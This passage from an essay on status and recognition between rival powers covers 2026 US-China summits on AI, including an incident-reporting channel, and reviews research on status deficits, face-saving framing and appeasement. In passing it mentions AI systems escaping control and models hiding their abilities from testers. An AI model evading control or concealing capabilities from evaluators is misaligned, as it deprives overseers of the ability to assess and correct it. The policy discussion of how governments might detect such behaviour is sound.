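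The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the American term, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and other outlets repeated the claim. Chinese usage does not support it. China's list of outcomes, published within a day of the American one, uses "AI" throughout and records no agreement about terms. According to Xinhua, Guo also used the ordinary term on 28 September when telling reporters that China was ready to continue the governments' dialogue on AI. In the Shenzhen readout, Xi uses "artificial intelligence" and only Trump uses "super intelligence".

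Xi may have said something polite in private that the Americans took as agreement, but neither he nor his officials have adopted Trump's word in public. It would have been awkward for them to adopt a word that an American president had invented a few weeks earlier. Beijing didn't contradict the White House either. It attributed the new word to Trump and kept using the old one.

Each government saved face simply by publishing its own text and keeping its own noun. The founders of IIASA, by contrast, spent months finding an adjective for "societies" that every government could accept. Separate texts work as long as they do not have to settle anything difficult. If the two governments ever write rules on what to report, they will need a single definition of an incident, or at least two definitions that cover the same events.

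### Respect, fairness and reciprocity

The United States and China alternated as hosts of the summits. Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi to Washington in September and Trump to Shenzhen in November. Xi is due in Miami in mid-December for the G20 summit of large economies, which will give each country two meetings at home. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump met Xi at the airport in September and that Xi did the same for him in November, which Xi had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. She adds that the Chinese hosts played both national anthems, although the November trip was not a state visit.

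The written language also moved towards equality. After the May summit the White House described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", in a passage that the China newsletter Sinocism quotes. By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xi repeated the phrase in Shenzhen. The word "respect" probably came from the Chinese side. Xi has asked American presidents for "mutual respect" since he first met President Obama as China's leader in 2013. Adding the word required no material concession from the United States, but the White House left it out of the title of its fact sheet aimed at Americans, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

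"Reciprocity" can mean different things to the two governments. Trump uses it mainly about trade, where he wants China to buy more and lower its barriers. In Xinhua's Japanese version of Guo's remarks, it appears as *taitō*, meaning "on an equal footing". An American reader can therefore take the word as a demand that China stop taking advantage of the United States, while an Asian reader can take it as an acknowledgement that the two countries have the same rank.

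Both governments also say they are building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability means a situation in which neither side has an incentive to strike first. American and Soviet negotiators used the term for decades, so applying it to China casts China as the other superpower, though Washington need not mean it that way. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts from May and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. In Shenzhen, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship. Such a plan would have to specify what the phrase means in practice, which might end the ambiguity.

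American officials did not always speak of China as an equal. After the Manhattan talks, Bessent stressed the importance of transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Guo's phrase in May, "two leading AI powers", had avoided a ranking. Bessent's remark placed China second but ahead of every other country, which may be why it caused no visible offence. China's acceptance of the incident channel within the week suggests that it could tolerate being called second.

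Who asked for the talks may have mattered as much as the wording. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. This presented the American proposal to a Chinese audience as proof of China's strength. A leader's offer is more likely to succeed if the rival can present it at home as a request, but seeing it that way can also encourage the rival to keep competing. In 1912, the Kaiser took Britain's willingness to talk as a sign of German strength and concluded that he should keep building ships.

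### What the United States kept back

Greer said that the Manhattan talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. These were the controls China had most consistently wanted to discuss. The United States tightened them further three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It thus gave China recognition while withholding the material concession China most wanted.

There are good reasons to keep chip sales out of the dialogue. If the talks had covered chips, China could have made its cooperation on incidents depend on getting them, and members of Congress would have accused the administration of trading away America's lead. An agreement about warnings is also useful to both countries whatever happens to chip sales. But excluding chips also means the United States can't use the dialogue to offer computing power in return for restraint.

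Trump was also wary of the restraint. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is compatible with his "minimum guardrails" if he means arrangements between two governments rather than rules for everyone. China takes the opposite position. Guo's September statement gave the United Nations the central role in governing AI. A private understanding between the two powers would treat China as a peer of the United States, but it fits poorly with China's claim to speak for countries left out of such arrangements.

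Each government also suspected that talk of AI's dangers was a trick by the other. That September, after leading figures in the industry called for stricter regulation, Trump dismissed warnings about human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China. Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings from Dario Amodei fearmongering meant to help the United States. Shortly before the May summit, the White House had also accused Chinese entities, in a memo, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Even while announcing the military agreement in November, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

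### Ceremony or a first channel

There is considerable evidence for scepticism about the dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the May summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found "no major breakthroughs" in September. By late November, six months after the presidents first agreed to talks, the two sides had exchanged airport welcomes and hugs, but neither government had published a rule on what to report or how to test a model.

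The usual reply is that agreements like this need a political framework before officials can work out the details. According to an analysis from Fudan University (2026), the May summit promoted the vision of "strategic stability" and helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable than the leaders' friendship alone would.

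China's past behaviour lends this some support. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China's defence ministry said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. This suggests that Beijing may refuse calls when it feels badly treated. It would have been easier for China to refuse, or later ignore, a channel that Washington had demanded during a quarrel or one that obliged only China to report.

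It is harder to show that equal treatment produced the channel. In 2024, China and the United States held AI talks and made a written statement on nuclear weapons without this year's ceremonies. Both also had a clear interest in learning early about any AI system that escaped control, and the summer's incidents made that interest more pressing. The courtesies may have let Xi agree sooner and with less criticism at home, but he agreed to little. China gave up no projects, accepted no inspections and has hardly any duties until the reporting rules are written. Such an undemanding offer needs little recognition to make it acceptable, so China's acceptance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a request for real restraint.

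An exchange of testing practice would come closer to a benefit offer. Laboratories would benefit from better ways to check whether a model can help design a weapon or hides its abilities from testers. China has its own researchers and could also contribute methods, so neither country would have to be the donor. The exchange could begin with published methods, which reveal little about either country's best models. Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Trump has resisted rules of that kind, and at the Miami meeting the two governments already have to finish a tariff deal and extend a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

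## Statistical and experimental tests of status accommodation

Scholars study the Anglo-German naval race or Japan's departure from the League partly because the governments concerned argued about rank. Cases chosen this way will make rank look important and leave out states that accepted a low place without complaint. Statistical and experimental studies are less open to this bias, but most of them test something narrower than one power granting recognition to another.

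Any test also has to define a concession separately from its result. Mehmetcik (2016), in *Accommodating Rising Powers*, a review of Paul's edited book on the subject, calls the book's definition of accommodation vague. A worse problem for testing is that Paul counts a concession as accommodation only when hostility falls, so accommodation can never fail by definition.

### Counting embassies

The best-known statistical test comes from Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016). A status deficit is the gap between the status a state believes it deserves and the status others give it. Neither is directly observable, so Renshon infers the first from the state's material power and the second from the diplomatic missions other states send to it. The standard data on missions run from 1817 to 2005.

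His measure weights embassies much as a search engine ranks web pages. An embassy counts for more if the state that sends it hosts embassies from important states, so one from the United States adds more to a country's score than one from a small island. He also sorts states into communities of peers, because a government may care far more about its rank among its neighbours than about its rank in the world.

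Renshon found that states with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Starting a conflict, and winning one, tended to raise a state's diplomatic standing over the next five and ten years. Deficits measured within a state's own community predicted conflict better than deficits measured in a single world ranking.

Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, praise the work but raise several doubts. Jack Levy gives a case that complicates the finding about communities. In his reading, Japan fought China in 1894–95, a war within East Asia, mainly to win a place among the great powers of the world. Robert Trager's doubt is more serious. A state's deficit is large, by definition, when it has a lot of power or little status, so power might be doing the work. Three imaginary states show the difficulty:

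| State | Rank in material power | Rank in diplomatic standing | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3rd | 10th | 7 places |
| B | 9th | 10th | 1 place |
| C | 3rd | 4th | 1 place |

If A fights more often than B, its greater strength could fully explain this, since strong states have more means to fight and more interests abroad. Comparing A with C rules out that explanation because the two are equally strong. A and C differ only in their embassies, so the reliability of the result depends on how well embassies measure status.

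Embassies are a rough measure of status. A government may open one for trade or to look after its emigrants, and it may close one because of a quarrel. Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) acknowledges that something else, such as a decline in trust, could both reduce a state's diplomatic ties and make war more likely.

Joslyn Barnhart argues in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics* that states compete harder for prestige after a public humiliation, often by taking territory or acquiring weapons to persuade others to listen to them. Humiliations can be dated, which makes it easier to establish whether they came before the aggression. But humiliated states have often just lost a war or a province, so they may also have material reasons to be aggressive.

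Even a firm link between status deficits and war would not show that granting status prevents war. In Renshon's account, states fight for status because fighting works. Granting status could therefore prevent a war by giving a state what it would otherwise have fought for, but if the grant came only after a threat, it could teach the state that threats work. His data can't distinguish these effects, because they record how much status a state had and not why others gave it.

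### An island nobody could win

An experimenter can change how people feel about their status while holding everything else constant. In the autumn of 2010, Renshon recruited 77 people from a Harvard course for senior officials. Most were American civil servants and military officers, including some candidates for promotion to general or admiral. He compared them with 64 people from the Boston area of similar age, sex and education.

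The experiment had two steps:

1. Each participant wrote a short essay about work. By random assignment, the subject was a situation in which they might lose status in the eyes of their peers, one in which they might gain it, or an ordinary day.
2. Each then played a game with real money. They began with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. Every turn they could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to fight for more land. Capturing the whole island would have paid 200 dollars.

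The computer left players worse off after every turn, and nobody won the island. A player who sent the maximum every turn would run out of soldiers on the seventh. The sensible course was to stop early, so the number of soldiers a player used measured how far they would go in pursuing a losing effort.

People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clear pattern appeared only when Renshon accounted for power, meaning how many people a participant had managed and how powerful they felt. Under the threat of losing status, participants with little power spent more than average and those with a lot of power spent less. Without that threat, power had no detectable effect on spending.

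Renshon concludes that fear of losing status impairs judgment and that power protects against it. The claim about fear is stronger than his results support. He had only 141 people in six groups, or about 26 officials and 21 others for each essay, and the effect he reports depends on how threat and power combine. Elected politicians may also differ from his officials. In decision tasks, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than other citizens to keep spending after a loss.

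The participants were also thinking about their own standing among colleagues, not their country's standing. Renshon replies that people who identify with a group feel threats to it as threats to themselves. He accepts that if they feel threats to the group less strongly than personal ones, his figures overstate the effect.

The essay about gaining status was the experiment's closest equivalent to recognition. It did not make people feel significantly higher in status than the essay about an ordinary day did, but the essay about losing status clearly made them feel lower. This weakly suggests that an insult may affect people more than an honour of similar size, though imagining a gain is a poor substitute for receiving one.

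### Can a Chinese leader back down?

The most direct evidence on face-saving framing comes from Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?* In 2015 they surveyed people in China about a hypothetical crisis between China and Japan in which China's leader makes a concession. They measured a baseline level of support for conceding, and then tested five ways the leader might go about it:

- pledging to use economic sanctions instead of force;
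- invoking the peaceful identity of the Chinese people;
- pointing out what a conflict would cost China's development;
- accepting mediation by the United Nations;
- backing down in the face of American military threats.

The first four raised approval of the leader above the baseline, while the fifth lowered it below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston infer that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American threats meant to make them yield could make it harder for them to do so.

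Only one of the four successful approaches appeals to Chinese national identity. Another, the argument about development, is clearly material. People seem willing to forgive a concession made for any respectable reason, provided the reason comes from their own government and not from a foreign threat. This makes face-saving easier than theories of status suggest, because the other side may only have to keep quiet rather than honour the conceding government.

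The experiment measured what citizens think of an imaginary leader, so it can't show whether a real leader wanted to concede. Because all five approaches describe what the Chinese leader does, it also did not test whether a foreign power can make conceding easier by what it grants.

In a later experiment on that question, *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) tested whether a state can make it easier for its opponent to concede by reassuring it, appealing to shared norms, or answering its threat with a counterthreat. All three could reduce public disapproval of backing down. The result for counterthreats seems to conflict with the earlier finding about American threats. One possible reason is that in the 2015 scenario the threat came from a third country intervening in a dispute between China and Japan.

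*Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* describes an experiment in which information about Western military action over Ukraine lowered Chinese support for an outright invasion of Taiwan but had a negligible effect on support for military coercion short of invasion. This result is compatible with the finding that foreign threats harden Chinese opinion, because withdrawing from a crisis while a foreign power is issuing threats is harder than deciding not to start a war.

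### When both sides claim the win

Kai Quek and several co-authors have since tested what happens when the rival government also makes public statements. In *Win-Win Deescalation*, Quek and Koo (2024) ran an experiment in China during the trade war with the United States. Some ways of describing backing down as a win reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government. But the United States could undo the effect by describing its own conduct in the same way, even if it was the one backing down. A leader who wants a rival to accept terms therefore has a practical reason not to claim victory publicly.

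Saving face at home may do nothing for a state's standing abroad. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, asked respondents about Japan's real dispute with China. Strategies that reduced the domestic political damage from backing down also made the Japanese public think Japan's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did not change how much foreigners thought it had suffered. If status is what other states acknowledge, such framing protects the government without helping the country's status.

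*Managing Nationalism* (Chan and Quek 2024) found that the kind of messages Beijing uses to calm anti-foreign feeling made Chinese citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though their feelings about the rival did not always change. That willingness may still be enough for an agreement. Highly patriotic people responded less, unless it was obvious to them that the government was trying to persuade them.

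Other experiments suggest that framing leaves some motives for refusal unchanged, including fear and the desire to gain more than the other side. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), Yeung and Quek found that when both countries profit from trade, people want their own to profit more. For *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), Bell and Quek surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Reminding them of reasons to feel safer, such as economic ties or nuclear deterrence, did not easily reduce the threat each public saw in the other. Brutger, Kertzer and Quek (2024) found in both countries that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire when they feel their identity or goals are threatened.

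Ordinary polls help show how much people in China want recognition at all. In a survey of 1,485 Chinese citizens that Quek described in Good Authority's *Nationalism in China is running high. Here’s how Beijing reins it in*, "raising international prestige" came last on a list of priorities, below military strength, which itself ranked below welfare, education and reducing inequality. Yet a survey of 2,506 mainland adults, conducted between late October 2025 and early January 2026, found that the public wanted Beijing to be an equal in its trade relations with the United States. The researchers called the public "ready to deal but not back down", according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026).

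The two surveys asked different questions, and their results are compatible. People can think prestige is a poor use of public money and still resent a foreign government that treats them as inferior. Renshon's essays provide similar evidence, since only the threat of loss changed how people felt. If this pattern holds, avoiding humiliation should do more to make terms acceptable than adding ceremonies.

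A material exchange can also change public opinion without granting honour. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports on hypothetical proposals in which China would give ground on its claims in the South China Sea. A plurality of the Chinese public supported negotiating if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States, a concession that would benefit China's security.

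### Prestige as an illusion

Scholars broadly agree that leaders and publics care about status. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), reviewing research on reputation and status as motives for war, described both groups as "often concerned, even obsessed". Sceptics dispute whether anyone can win status from others, measure it, or show that it changed a decision.

Jonathan Mercer argues in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that states cannot win prestige. He says policymakers treat their own pride or shame as evidence of how other states see theirs, instead of analysing those states' views. They also have political and psychological reasons to explain away other states' impressive conduct. Each government therefore believes it has earned admiration that hardly any other government gives. Mercer concludes that states should stop spending resources to gain prestige.

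Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025) takes its evidence from the South African War of 1899–1902, in which Britain defeated the Boers. Even in Britain, the elite disagreed about how the war had affected the country's standing. Some thought that fighting so far away had raised it, and others thought that Britain's "uncivilized" methods had lowered it.

Mercer's argument is a good reason not to build battleships for show, but it is a weaker objection to status accommodation, because much of what an established power can grant does not depend on admiration. A Security Council veto works whether or not the other members respect the country that casts it. And if leaders judge their country's standing by their own pride, a visible honour might satisfy them even if no third government thinks better of them.

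But a rival that explains away its competitor's successes can also explain away its competitor's courtesy, as the Kaiser did when he took Britain's willingness to talk for fear. In three experiments on threats, Quek's earlier paper *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) found that people who sacrificed something to show their resolve expected it to impress their opponents more than it did. Recognition is a different message from a threat, but a government that makes a political sacrifice to honour a rival could be disappointed in the same way.

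### A slippery concept, and the replies

MacDonald and Parent criticise the research on status. They argue that scholars do not agree on whether status comes from impressive means, such as aircraft carriers, or from virtuous ends, such as giving aid, or on who decides what counts. A researcher can therefore choose whichever ranking fits the behaviour in question. Researchers also often infer a status motive because they can find no good material reason for a policy, but someone else may later find one.

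Leaders' statements do not settle whether a state is acting for status or security either. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to take "second place among the Powers". Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia's leaders were thinking mostly about status. Levy reads it as a fear that other states would stop believing Russia's threats, and that the balance of power would shift as a result. He points out that Sazonov, reporting to the tsar the next day, wrote little about honour and a good deal about Austrian control of the Balkans. The two readings call for different concessions, because recognition might help a state that fears for its rank but does not restore the credibility of a threat.

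Steven Ward objects to how Larson and Shevchenko use social identity theory, the psychological theory on which they base their three responses to low standing. The theory is about people in groups. In psychology, mobility means that a person leaves a low-status group for a better one, as when a citizen emigrates. A state can't leave itself, so copying the great powers in order to join them isn't mobility in this sense. Ward also criticizes early work for treating the state as one person and ignoring the politics by which individual feelings become policy.

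The most useful reply is to accept this last complaint and apply the theory to domestic politics. A leader who does not care about rank still has to worry about it if voters, officers or party colleagues care. Powers and Renshon found in 2023 that setbacks abroad tend to raise concern about status at home and lower approval of the president. They add, as Beaumont notes, that politicians can recast such events in real life.

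Beaumont goes further and proposes studying the theories of status that governments and their opponents themselves put forward. These theories can have effects even when other countries do not accept them. When Britain was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system in the 2000s, its government called the country a "leader of nuclear disarmament". Few foreigners recognised any such ranking, but the claim helped the government win over its own anti-nuclear supporters.

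This approach explains why face-saving framing can work at home and fail abroad. It also weakens the case for status accommodation as a general tool. If each government can invent a ranking in which it does well, foreign recognition is only one source of national pride, and a government may be able to do without it. A government's opponents can also invent rankings and present any honour as an insult, as Advani did with India's nuclear agreement.

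Ward's remedy, in *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations*, is to ask which reserved rights are at stake, as when the United States denied Japan's claims to equal status before the Second World War. This makes recognition easier to observe, because one can check whether a state received a vote, a fleet or an exemption. It also shows a limit of recognition, since a rival may want equal rank only to gain a right that the established power considers dangerous, and praise is no substitute for that right.

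### When a concession invites the next demand

Critics of any concession to a rival will cite the Munich Agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Six months later he occupied Prague. Paul distinguishes accommodation from appeasement, but a government weighing a concession can't know what its rival will demand next.

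The political scientist Stephen Rock tried to establish when concessions work by comparing five cases in *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000): Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900 and to Nazi Germany in the 1930s, British and American concessions to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, and American concessions to Iraq before it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and to North Korea in the 1990s. Rock concludes that the result depends on what the rival wants, what it receives, and what other reasons it has to settle. A state that acts mainly from insecurity may need only inducements, and threats will frighten it further. A state that acts from greed may take whatever it can get, so threats need to accompany the inducements.

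Five cases are too few to support a rule, and their outcomes can change after they are studied. Rock wrote while North Korea was still keeping its plutonium reactor frozen in return for fuel and a promise of new reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Further demands do not prove that a rival is insatiable. The United States kept making demands on Britain after the Venezuela dispute, but they all concerned one region that Britain was already leaving. Hitler, by contrast, justified taking the Sudetenland by saying that Germans belonged in Germany, a reason that did not cover his later occupation of Prague. So it helps to get a rival to state the principle behind its claim, and then check whether its next claim fits.

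A leader can also attach a test to the grant. The test is informative only if a rival with limited aims would pass it much more often than one with open-ended aims. In the following illustration, the numbers are invented and the leader initially considers the two kinds of rival equally likely.

| Test | Limited rival passes | Open-ended rival passes | Chance the rival is limited if it passes | Chance if it refuses |
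|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend a ceremony in its honour | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Publish a promise of restraint | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Admit inspectors | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

A rival's acceptance of inspectors is strong evidence that its aims are limited, but its enthusiasm for ceremonies is no evidence, because states with broader aims enjoy them too. A refusal is harder to interpret, since a state with limited aims may also fear spies or find inspection degrading. The leading state could then offer to accept the same inspections. If the rival still refuses, humiliation is a less likely reason, though it may still fear spies.

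A rival power may be divided over what it wants. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* found that nine in ten Chinese wanted their country to take an active part in world affairs, but disagreed over whether it should share leadership or dominate. Governments can be divided too, as Japan's navy was over the Washington treaty. A test result may therefore reflect only which side is in charge that year.

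Recognition through a shared communiqué or a chairmanship adds nothing to a rival's army, unlike the concessions that gave appeasement its name. Britain and France misjudged Germany and made it stronger by letting it take the Sudetenland, which contained most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. A veto or access to sensitive technology also gives a rival something it can use, so the leader should grant those in stages, and only after the rival has passed a test that would have been hard to fake.
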